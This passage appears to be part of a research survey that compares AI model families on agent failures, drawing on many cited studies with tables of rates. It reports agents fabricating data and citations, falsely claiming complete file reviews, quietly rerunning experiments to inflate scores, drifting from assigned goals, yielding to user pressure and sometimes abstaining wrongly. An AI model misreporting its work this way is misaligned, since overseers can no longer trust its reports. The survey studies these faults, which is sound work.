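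How a tool fails affects how often agents fabricate. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) covers 2,100 runs in which four agents used deliberately broken tools. Agents fabricated most often when a tool returned a truncated but plausible result, doing so in 38.3% of those runs. When the tool was plainly unavailable, they tended to report that. Across all faults, DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs, while the rates for Claude Haiku and two Llama models ranged from 19% to 26%. Claude Haiku recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, so a difference in ability doesn't easily explain why it fabricated more than three times as often. But the choice of model accounted for only 3.8% of the variance in fabrication, and the type of fault for 6.1%. Most of the variance came from other things, such as the particular task and luck.

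A model's false claim to have used a tool can come from the harness rather than dishonesty in the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) looked for fabricated tool use in the faulty runs of 13 models. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for a small model based on Llama. The proprietary models had 469 faulty runs in which no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the tool could start, so the answer reported the result the model expected, not one from the tool. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this harness and in 93.5% with a different interface.

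On long tasks, agents can also make false claims when they report on work they handed to subagents. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them.

An agent can overstate its results even when nothing has failed. Suppose it runs the same experiment ten times and the scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten scores will be, on average, about 1.5 points above the true level. If the agent reports only that score, it misleads the reader even though the score is real.

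### Three agents do a consultant's work

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) claim in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* that three leading research agents each fail in a distinctive way. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and Gemini 3.1 Pro the same 70 management consulting tasks. Each task came with two to four files, and many tasks contained traps. In one task, the main benchmark for the length of a customer call was 5.5 minutes, but a footnote in a policy document corrected it to 6.2.

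Former consultants scored every response from 0 to 3 on five criteria, and each response also had about 15 pass-or-fail checks. To be acceptable, a response had to average at least 2.5 and pass at least 80% of the checks. o3's responses were acceptable on 15.7% of tasks, and Claude's and Gemini's on 12.9% each. On a combined score out of 100, o3 averaged 61.4, Gemini 52.6 and Claude 38.5. Only the gap between o3 and Claude was statistically significant. Part of that gap came from a rule that set a response's combined score to zero if it scored zero on any criterion. Without that rule, Claude's average rises to 50.2 and o3's barely changes.

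To compare how the agents failed, the researchers had a language model tag the consultants' written comments. Each number below is the count of tasks, out of 70, that received the tag:

| Tag | o3 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated data | 17 | 48 | 16 |
| Arithmetic errors that spread to later figures | 37 | 38 | 21 |
| Irrelevant material | 10 | 28 | 21 |
| Missing section | 16 | 25 | 16 |
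| Files not read | 3 | 27 | 4 |
| Technical failure | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Missed the trap | 10 | 24 | 13 |
| Invented citation | 11 | 7 | 5 |

Asthana and colleagues conclude that Claude produces content when it can't reach its sources, that o3 makes cascading arithmetic errors and invents citations, and that Gemini suffers technical collapse. In their example for Claude, a report on delivery riders in India cited a Chinese datasheet for an electronic component and two programming questions from Stack Overflow. All three pages exist, so a check for dead links would not have flagged them.

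o3's signature is the least convincing. Claude made cascading arithmetic errors on one more task than o3 did. These errors do make up a larger share of o3's tags (33%, against 19% for Claude), but that is mostly because Claude had so many other problems. The difference in invented citations, 11 against 7, could easily be chance. Gemini's lead in technical failures is just as small, although it did make the same programming mistake in several separate responses when it tried to create Word documents. That mistake may well be characteristic of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it's too specific to tell us much about Gemini models in general.

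Claude's lead in fabricated data is much larger, so the reliability of the tags matters more. A Claude model, Opus 4.5, assigned them. Favouritism towards its own family would have hidden Claude's fabrications, so it can't explain the result, but inaccuracy might. The researchers checked the tags against a second classifier, which searched the comments for set patterns of words. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of tags that both classifiers assigned divided by the number that at least one assigned. The mean was 0.339, about the same as when each classifier assigns two tags and they share one. A pattern search misses unusual wording, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the language model was wrong, but the second classifier adds little support for its tags.

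The consultants' scores are a better check because they don't depend on either classifier. For data integrity, which covers the accuracy of facts, figures and citations, Claude scored below 2 out of 3 on 47 tasks, o3 on 29 and Gemini on 26. Claude was less accurate than the other two on these tasks, but it scored below 2 only about 1.6 times as often as o3, compared with a ratio of 2.8 for the fabrication tags.

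Claude also failed to read its files on 27 tasks, which may have made it more likely to invent data. If the tags are right, this can't explain the whole gap between Claude and o3. Even if Claude fabricated data on all 27 of those tasks, it also did so on at least 21 of the other 43 (49%), while o3 did so on at most 25% of the tasks where it read its files.

It's less clear that the problem is specific to Claude. Each agent ran through its own maker's interface, and the o3 and Gemini agents were set up for long research, while Claude was a general model with web search. File access also changed between rounds of testing. o3 had 20 tasks with unread files in an earlier round and only three in this one. In parts of the paper's appendix, which seem to describe a round of 42 tasks, o3 is the agent that fabricates and Claude ranks first. Fabrication may therefore depend more on which agent had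 trouble opening its files than on which company made it.

### Overstated research results

Epoch AI's test of autonomous research shows more clearly how an agent presents a weak result. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way to train a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen.

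Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. It also made training much slower, and at equal running time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models reported more than this. When they stopped making progress, they reran nearly identical training runs and kept the ones that happened to score well. Their transcripts show that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and for only some of its measurements, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail as if they were new and useful, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, and they are unsure how much of this was intentional cheating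 rather than confusion.

Two newer models, which had probably seen the human method in their training data, were no more open about it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, but never mentioned the method in its write-up, although it had searched the code for the method's name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method, gave up on it, and then presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main innovation.

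Models from two makers overstated their work in very similar ways on a task where an honest report would have meant admitting failure. One task can't show which maker's models do this more. Fable 5 did slightly better because it made a partial disclosure and Sol made none, but a second attempt might have reversed that. Prime Intellect, an AI company that tested Fable 5, Sol and Kimi K3 on autonomous research, found that the models differed in how they interpreted noisy results, so a larger comparison might find real differences.

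In October, Epoch also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it set a text limit too low for the tested models to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The agent was confident in this finding and did not recognize that it had caused the failures itself, but nothing in the account suggests that it meant to deceive.

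*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) covers the November round, which tested newer versions. None of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and they preferred their own output to better human work. A model that overrates its work will tend to oversell it even when it reports its sincere judgment. Models in general showed this preference, so Fable 5.2's higher score is evidence of better work and not of more honest reporting.

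### Who claims to have read everything?

The system cards that companies publish to describe a new model's tests and risks include some figures on false reports by the model. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its recent cards, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding work. According to R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges in the card "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". But each company tests its own models in its own way, so the cards are of little use for comparing families.

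*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on the same set of tasks. Each agent had to review a folder of files, for example to audit a billing system's security or vet a collection of mathematical proofs, and state the scope of its review. The files all fitted in every model's context window and nothing was broken, so each agent could have read them all.

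The researchers checked the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. They were lenient and counted a file as read if the agent had seen one line unique to it. Even so, agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agent had told the user:

| Model | Harness | Incomplete reviews | Falsely claimed a full review | Said nothing about the gap | Disclosed the gap |
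|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 75 of 100 | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 60 of 100 | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code | 60 of 100 | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Claude Code | 67 of 100 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Code | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |
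| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Codex | 82 of 100 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | Grok Build | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Antigravity | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Gemini refused three of the five tasks, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with the rest.

The harness, rather than the model family, may explain why the Claude and GPT-5.6 models failed differently. The Claude models made false claims but were rarely silent about a gap, while all three GPT-5.6 models hardly ever disclosed one. However, Smyth and colleagues ran the four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in the same harness as the Claude models, Anthropic's Claude Code, and their results were similar to Claude's. Together, the open-weight models falsely claimed a full review in 61% of their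 incomplete runs, said nothing in 14% and disclosed the gap in 25%. The three Claude models' combined figures were 65%, 8% and 27%. All seven models in Claude Code were silent less often than any of the five models in other harnesses.

Something in Claude Code, perhaps its built-in instructions for reporting work, may lead agents to state what a review covered, whether or not the statement is true. If so, the difference between Claude and GPT would be partly due to the tools they ran in, Claude Code and Codex. Running GPT-5.6 in Claude Code on these tasks would test this.

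Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. Requiring agents to use subagents increased the number of files they covered, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

### Does any ranking of families hold?

*AgentDecept* (2026) is a useful comparison because it tested some of the same versions, all with the same tool interface. It put agents under pressure during tasks and checked whether they made claims that the evidence didn't support. Gemini 3.1 Pro made unsupported claims at the highest rate, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was also among the worse models. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made few. Claude Opus 5 made none in the runs with a clear verdict.

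Opus 5 also had the lowest share of misleading reviews in the file-reading test, but it still falsely claimed a full review in 36 of 61 incomplete runs. It made this false claim no less often than GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it disclosed gaps in other runs where those two often didn't mention them. Opus 5 may honestly report an obstacle it runs into but be careless about files it skips. That would fit the broken-tool experiments, in which agents were more honest about a plain failure than about a partial result.

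Models in the same family can differ as much as models from different families. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 108 long professional tasks. The researchers reran each task's grading program on the agent's saved output, and counted a false claim only when the agent had claimed success and the new grade confirmed that it had failed. This separates false reports from grading errors, though it can't show that the agent knew its report was false. Claude Opus had the fewest confirmed false claims, 17, and Claude Sonnet had the most, 55. These counts exaggerate any difference in honesty, because an agent that fails more often has more chances to claim success falsely. In the file reviews, where the rates cover only incomplete work, Sonnet 5 misled the user in 83% of cases and Opus 5 in 59%.

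In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, models invented less when the prompt named an alternative to answering, such as reporting that a value was unavailable. Keeping or removing the instruction to defer to the tool's output made no comparable difference. A ranking of models from a test that requires an answer may therefore not hold in a test that lets them abstain. A general invitation to be open doesn't seem to be enough, since Smyth and colleagues asked every agent how it had scoped its review and 80% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

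No ranking of whole families holds across these tests. Claude had the most fabricated data in the consulting work, but one Claude version made the fewest unsupported claims under pressure. DeepSeek-V4 invented the least when tools failed, while the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash misled users about as often as Gemini in the file reviews. Gemini perhaps shows the strongest signs of a family tendency to declare success too early. Two versions did so under pressure, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when diagnosing computer faults. But in the consulting work, Gemini had about as few cases of fabricated data as o3 and a third as many as Claude.

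## Which models hold on to a mistaken belief or lose sight of their goal?

An agent can report honestly and still be wrong about the state of its work or about what its owner asked for. Several such faults are easy to confuse, and the bakery's bookkeeping agent could have any of them.

An agent that manages a bakery's accounts and orders holds on to a false belief if it keeps blaming the bank after entering the rent twice itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro held on to a false belief in this way when it was convinced that it was trapped in the AI Village. The bakery agent repeats a useless action if it downloads the same bank statement forty times with identical results, perhaps without believing anything false. It drifts from its goal if the owner told it to keep costs down but it starts ordering the most expensive flour after weeks of e-mails from the head baker about quality. It makes the opposite mistake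 to holding on to a false belief if it gives up a true one, for example by changing a correct tax figure because the owner insists that it looks too high.

"Belief" here means only what a model states and acts on, because that is all these studies measure.

### Sliding from one goal to another

Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* uses a stock-trading simulation in which an agent manages a fund with one assigned goal, either high profits or low carbon emissions, while receiving e-mails and news articles in favor of the other. The drift score compares the agent's purchases under this pressure with its purchases without it. An agent that puts 80% of its budget into stocks that suit its goal without the pressure, but only 60% with it, scores 0.2.

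Four models were tested over 30 trading quarters, with 20 runs for each setting. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. The two larger models behaved alike, as did the two smaller ones, even though the models in each pair came from different companies. A prompt that called profit the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

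In a harder test, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily, for up to 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens), and then switch back on its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones. All four models drifted more by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them, so checking only new purchases would miss much of the problem.

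Distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift, since most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the first phase with filler of the same length. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's own messages with random strings, drift grew with the number of those messages. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, which resembles self-conditioning. However, most of the correlations behind this conclusion were not statistically significant.

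Newer models hardly drifted in this simulation unless they took over from a drifting agent. Menon and colleagues also had them take over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after it should have switched goals. When the temporary goal had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within the next ten quarters. The others generally spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted most in the older study, so not every GPT model is as steady as GPT-5.1.

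GPT-5 mini, a related model, also stayed on course after a takeover in the trading simulation, but this may not extend to other tasks. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a rule to follow through 12 requests, while comments in the code argued against it. One rule favoured speed over repeated security checks. By the ninth request, GPT-5 mini was breaking it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly ever broke it, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run.

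The models also drifted in different directions. When a rule required the agents to export user data without anonymizing it, GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 drifted towards privacy under pressure. Grok drifted the other way, exporting identifiable data after being instructed to protect privacy. Some owners would welcome the drift towards privacy, especially as some of the comments warned of audits and fines, so these results are better evidence of what the models prioritize than of how well they remember a goal.

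### Giving way to argument

Beliefs can also change without any conflict over goals. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a set of questions, gave them something to discuss or read, and asked again. The discussions lasted up to ten rounds and concerned moral dilemmas and unsafe requests. The reading consisted of up to 80,000 words of political writing, with survey questions before and after. The figures show how often a model's position changed:

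| | Stated view, after debate | Stated view, after persuasion with facts | Stated view, after reading | Choice of action, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 6.7% | 17.8% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | not tested |
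| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | not tested |

GPT-5 seemed twice as easy to persuade as Claude in a debate, but the gap disappeared when the models had to act on their views. Claude's views shifted more than GPT-5's after reading. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B changed its stated views about as rarely as Claude did, so being made by OpenAI doesn't explain GPT-5's result. Many of the questions have no agreed answer, so changing position isn't necessarily a mistake.

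*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right, in eight models from eight developers, with reasoning switched off. Many of the questions had right answers. A simulated user asked a question and then pushed a wrong answer, or one side of an open question, for three more turns.

Models ended up adopting the user's answer on 1.3% of well-known facts, 77.0% of personal choices, and 29.7% of hard logic puzzles, where refuting that answer took many clues. Removing the type of question from a statistical model of the results reduced its fit (McFadden's R²) by 0.485, compared with 0.139 for the choice of language model and 0.009 for the style of pressure. On the hard puzzles, models gave in 35.5% of the time when they couldn't solve the problem and 3.5% when they could. Most of these concessions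 came from models that couldn't solve the problem.

Differences between models can still be large. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a student insists that correct engineering work is wrong. Gemini 4 Argon upheld the correct work 98.5% of the time, Claude Fable 5.1 92.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 80.0% and GLM-5.3-Flash 46.5%. Ability explains only part of these differences, because GLM-5.3-Flash gave in on half of the problems it had solved by itself.

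### Holding on to an early mistake

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested what happens when a user reveals a task gradually. They split complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user supplied at most one piece per turn. For example, a baker might ask how long an order will take, then mention its size, and only later say that one oven is broken. The experiment covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 conversations.

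Models performed an average of 39% worse when an instruction was split across several turns than when they received it all at once. They tended to answer before they had enough information and then rely on that answer. Models kept 95% of their performance when they received all the pieces in one message, so dividing the instruction into pieces did little harm by itself. The performance of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fell even with only two turns.

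Model families hardly differed. In multi-turn conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept 65.9% of its single-turn performance, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64.5% and OpenAI's o3 64.1%. All 15 models fell between 50.5% and 66.1%, and the two Claude models nearly spanned that range, with the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 52.4%. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to misunderstandings between user and model, not a lack of ability. They reduced the drop in several models, which supports their explanation, but that explanation doesn't point to a difference between families either.

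A better place to look for one is the search experiment of Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. They then interfered with the start of each search in one of three ways: suggesting a wrong answer, filling the history with ten steps of fruitless work, or listing a misleading document first. The table gives the harm in percentage points, so zero means no effect:

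| | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | Fewer changes of strategy after fruitless work | More wrong answers when the misleading document came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 6.7 | 21.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 7.5 | 16.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | 15.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 3.6 | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 5.0 | 45.5 |
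| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 63.5 | 34.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 17.4 | 7.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 66.0 |

The comparison for fruitless work uses a neutral history of the same length, so length can't explain the result. GLM-5 declined to choose an answer in 89% of the trials in the last column, so its low score there is less impressive than it looks.

After a wrong suggestion, the two GPT-5.6 models lost similar amounts of accuracy in a similar way. Their searches followed the suggestion, and contrary documents appeared in their results much less often (by 55.5 points for Luna and 41.0 for Sol). Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 found contrary documents as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. The newer Claude models lost no accuracy.

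This is decent evidence that families can differ, but the searches allowed at most 12 tool calls, far fewer than a long task needs. In addition, the wrong suggestion came from the user, so a model that defers to users would get the same score as one that holds on to its own ideas.

Models often notice contrary evidence but fail to revise their conclusions correctly. In the reasoning tests of *DERELAB* (2026), GPT-5-mini recognized that new information weakened a conclusion 95.4% of the time, but revised its answer correctly only 20.3% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B had nearly the same gap. Bias towards existing conclusions was statistically significant in 17 of the 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning in *DERELAB*, so the fault is common across families. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar problem in YC-Bench, where it wrote correct rules and then dropped them.

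### Can a model be both open-minded and firm?

A message that contradicts a model may contain evidence or only insistence. If the model can't easily tell the two apart, a change that makes it more resistant to one will also make it more resistant to the other.

Suppose a model scores how convincing each message seems and changes its answer when the score passes a threshold. Messages with good evidence score 2 on average and messages that merely insist score 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 1.5, the model ignores 31% of the messages with good evidence and gives in to 31% of the insistent ones. With a threshold of 2.5, it gives in to only 7% of the insistent messages but ignores 69% of those with good evidence. The model can reduce both errors at once only by getting better at telling evidence from insistence.

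*Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) measures stubbornness and sycophancy on questions that a model already answers correctly. The test gives the model a user's unsupported claim, a document that supports a different answer, or both. When the model gets both, keeping its original answer counts as stubbornness, adopting the user's as sycophancy, and adopting the document's as a successful update. However, the documents are deliberately false, so a model that the test counts as stubborn is also resisting misinformation.

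Two of Menon and colleagues' trading tests allow a similar comparison between families. In one, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) after 15 quarters. In the other, they left the system prompt alone and had a user ask for the opposite goal:

| | Adopted the system prompt's new goal | Kept the system prompt's goal against the user |
|---|---|---|
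| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini | Yes | In every run |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without thinking | Yes | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | More than any other model outside GPT |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | No | Rarely |

Gemini changed too readily and Qwen not readily enough, which fits the trade-off. But the trade-off isn't inevitable, since the two GPT models avoided both faults and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had both. *SPINE* (2026), which puts models under pressure for many turns, also found that models that resist better are more likely to recover after partly giving in.

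A low rate of giving in can also be misleading. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4.1 gave in 13.0% of the time and o3 18.0%, but GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept statements as true that it had little room to become more agreeable.

### Failing to look further

An agent that keeps repeating itself may have failed to look for new information or to use what it already knew. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates these faults with a grid map on which the agent sees only the squares around it. The agent has to find a goal, but must first complete other tasks in the right order.

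The state of the map determines what the agent should do. If the agent knows of no task it can complete, it has to explore. If the goal is ready, it has to go there, which is exploitation. A move is bad if it brings the agent no closer to any useful square. When either exploration or exploitation would be reasonable, a bad move counts as an error of both kinds.

That rule would miss an agent that paces between two useful squares, because each move brings it closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore keep a second score, S = c + e + n, which restarts whenever the agent makes progress. In this score, c is the number of loops the agent has closed, e is the number of uses of the same passage beyond two, and n is the number of visits to the same square beyond two. When several squares would be useful, a move that raises S is an error even if it brings the agent closer to one of them.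 The agent can walk into a dead end and back once without penalty.

Across 13 models, exploration error strongly predicted success (R² = 0.947), while exploitation error had almost no relation to it (R² = 0.006). The experiment's design partly guarantees this, because an agent that finds no tasks can't finish and has few chances to misuse information. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but in the second half of a run Claude tended to head straight for the goal, while Gemini tended to keep exploring on the way.

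The harness had a large effect on success rates. When it gave the agent a running summary of squares visited and tasks available, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's success rate rose from 51.9% to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's from 63.0% to 92.6%. Both kinds of error fell, although the summary contained only information the agent had already seen.

Some models keep returning to places they have already visited even when they have a better map. In *MNIST-PRO* (2026), where agents explore a partly hidden image, a grid map reduced Gemini 3.6 Flash's repeat visits from 16.3% to 6.1% on the easier level. On the harder level, 46.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's visits were repeats even with the same kind of map, while Claude Fable 5's rate stayed low.

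Models often seem to explore too little. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose between two partners over 50 rounds. All the models tested settled on one partner within a few rounds and often stayed with the worse one. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) had five models divide a budget between testing new candidates and retesting promising ones. Three spent most of it on retesting, while another relied on single noisy readings. A list of untried candidates reduced the retesting, so some of those models may have retested because they couldn't come up with new candidates.

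*Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (armincat, 2026) describes a trial during ordinary use at the company Funnel, which randomly assigned each data-analysis task to GLM-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.8. GLM ran one successful database query 113 times in one task and 254 times in another. It is hard to say how far the model was to blame, because in one of these cases it was trying to get more data from a tool that only ever showed 20 rows.

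GLM averaged 19 tool calls per task and Opus averaged 11. But the tools didn't clearly separate previews from full results, nothing stopped repeated calls, and some saved instructions named tables that didn't exist. Opus worked around most of these problems. Each task went to only one model, so it is unknown how Opus would have handled the two tasks where GLM got stuck.

### Family, version or reasoning?

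Reasoning before answering helps with some of these faults. When Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning, the models' concession rates on hard puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero. In the trading simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually adopted the system prompt's new goal with thinking enabled, but usually failed to without it.

Reasoning doesn't always help, though. When Menon and colleagues moved their pressure test to a hospital emergency queue, Sonnet 4.5 drifted with thinking but not without it, in five runs of each. Laban and Hayashi found that two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got lost as badly as the other models. Reasoning probably helps most when the model already has the information to check a claim. It can't supply a detail that the user hasn't mentioned yet. It may also encourage guessing, since the reasoning models wrote answers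 about a third longer, and longer answers contained more assumptions.

Most of the other differences are more closely tied to the version or the task than to the family. The newer Claude models' resistance to a wrong suggestion is the best candidate for a family trait, because it appears in two generations and in both Sonnet and Opus. If it is one, it is narrow, since Opus 5 was slower than most models to abandon fruitless work. The GPT-5 models' steadiness in the trading simulation is harder to interpret, because both models use reasoning and Menon and colleagues had no version without it for comparison.

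## What do models leave out or alter in long inputs and documents?

An agent that keeps to its goal and believes nothing false can still misinform its owner by leaving something out. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) gives an example from an AI assistant whose memory recorded that the user had an attached garage. When the user asked where to set up a generator out of the rain, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered, "Under an eave or awning." That answer would pass a fact-check, but it omits the warning about carbon monoxide. An owner can check an invented invoice against the supplier's records, but will notice a missing warning only if they already know there should be one.

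Information can go missing in several ways. The bakery's agent may never find the list of cash refunds among its other files. It may read the list but leave it out of the summary, or lose three refunds while reformatting the ledger. It may skip a required step, such as the weekly check against the bank statement. It may also decline to give a profit figure, which the owner will at least notice. Declining may be right if the records are incomplete.

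The file reviews by Smyth and colleagues help to separate failing to find a fact from failing to report it. Agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read every line needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time when they hadn't. They therefore left about one defect in six unreported even after reading everything relevant, although they may not have recognized some of these as defects.

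### Why AI judges miss omissions

Models are bad at identifying missing text, even when given the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, lists of numbers and code changes. The score, F1, rewards a model for naming missing lines and penalizes it for naming lines that are still there. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 69.6%, both with thinking enabled, while GPT-4.1 scored 49.3%. When the task was to find inserted foreign lines instead, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code.

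Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because of attention, the mechanism that lets a model look up relevant parts of its input. A deleted line leaves nothing to look up. In support of this explanation, marking each deletion with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. The ranking of families is less certain, because the large differences between them come from the poems and numbers. On code changes, GPT-4o beat Gemini 2.5 Flash and came within a point of Claude.

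AI judges have the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower. Eight judge designs scored it lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Chance would be 50%. Doctors in a separate study caught both kinds of error at about the same rate.

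Different wording and repeated votes didn't fix this. The judge did better when it first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A failure profile that relies on an AI judge's open-ended reading of a run probably undercounts omissions for every model family. ShellBench should undercount them less, because its judge checked a fixed list of requirements.

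### Abstentions, wrong answers and stray text

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), the best-known comparison of how model families handle long inputs, covers 18 models and almost 200,000 model calls. In the main experiments, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked the same question about it as they added more irrelevant text. Every model's accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning.

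The families differed when the text also contained distractors, such as a professor's best writing advice when the question was about a classmate's. Claude models gave the fewest wrong answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that no answer could be found. GPT models gave the most wrong answers, often in confident wording. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so bias towards its own family can't explain why GPT models did worst.

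Models that abstain can fail to find a fact and wrongly report that it is missing. In another test, models answered questions about a user's chat history, given either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300). Claude models had the largest performance gap between the two, mainly because they abstained. When asked how many days separated a gardening workshop from planting tomatoes, Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history didn't give the dates, although it did. This error is safer than giving a wrong number. Older Claude models did better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the full histories, so not all Claude models were this cautious.

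Chroma also had models copy a text made of one repeated word, with a single different word somewhere in it. Gemini models began adding text that wasn't in the original at around 500 to 750 words. While copying the word "orange", Gemini 2.5 Pro once produced what looks like a web address about sheriff's deputies in California. Added text was most widespread in Gemini, but some GPT models also produced it, and Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Claude Opus 4 refused 2.89% of these tasks, sometimes over copyright, and GPT-4.1 refused 2.55%.

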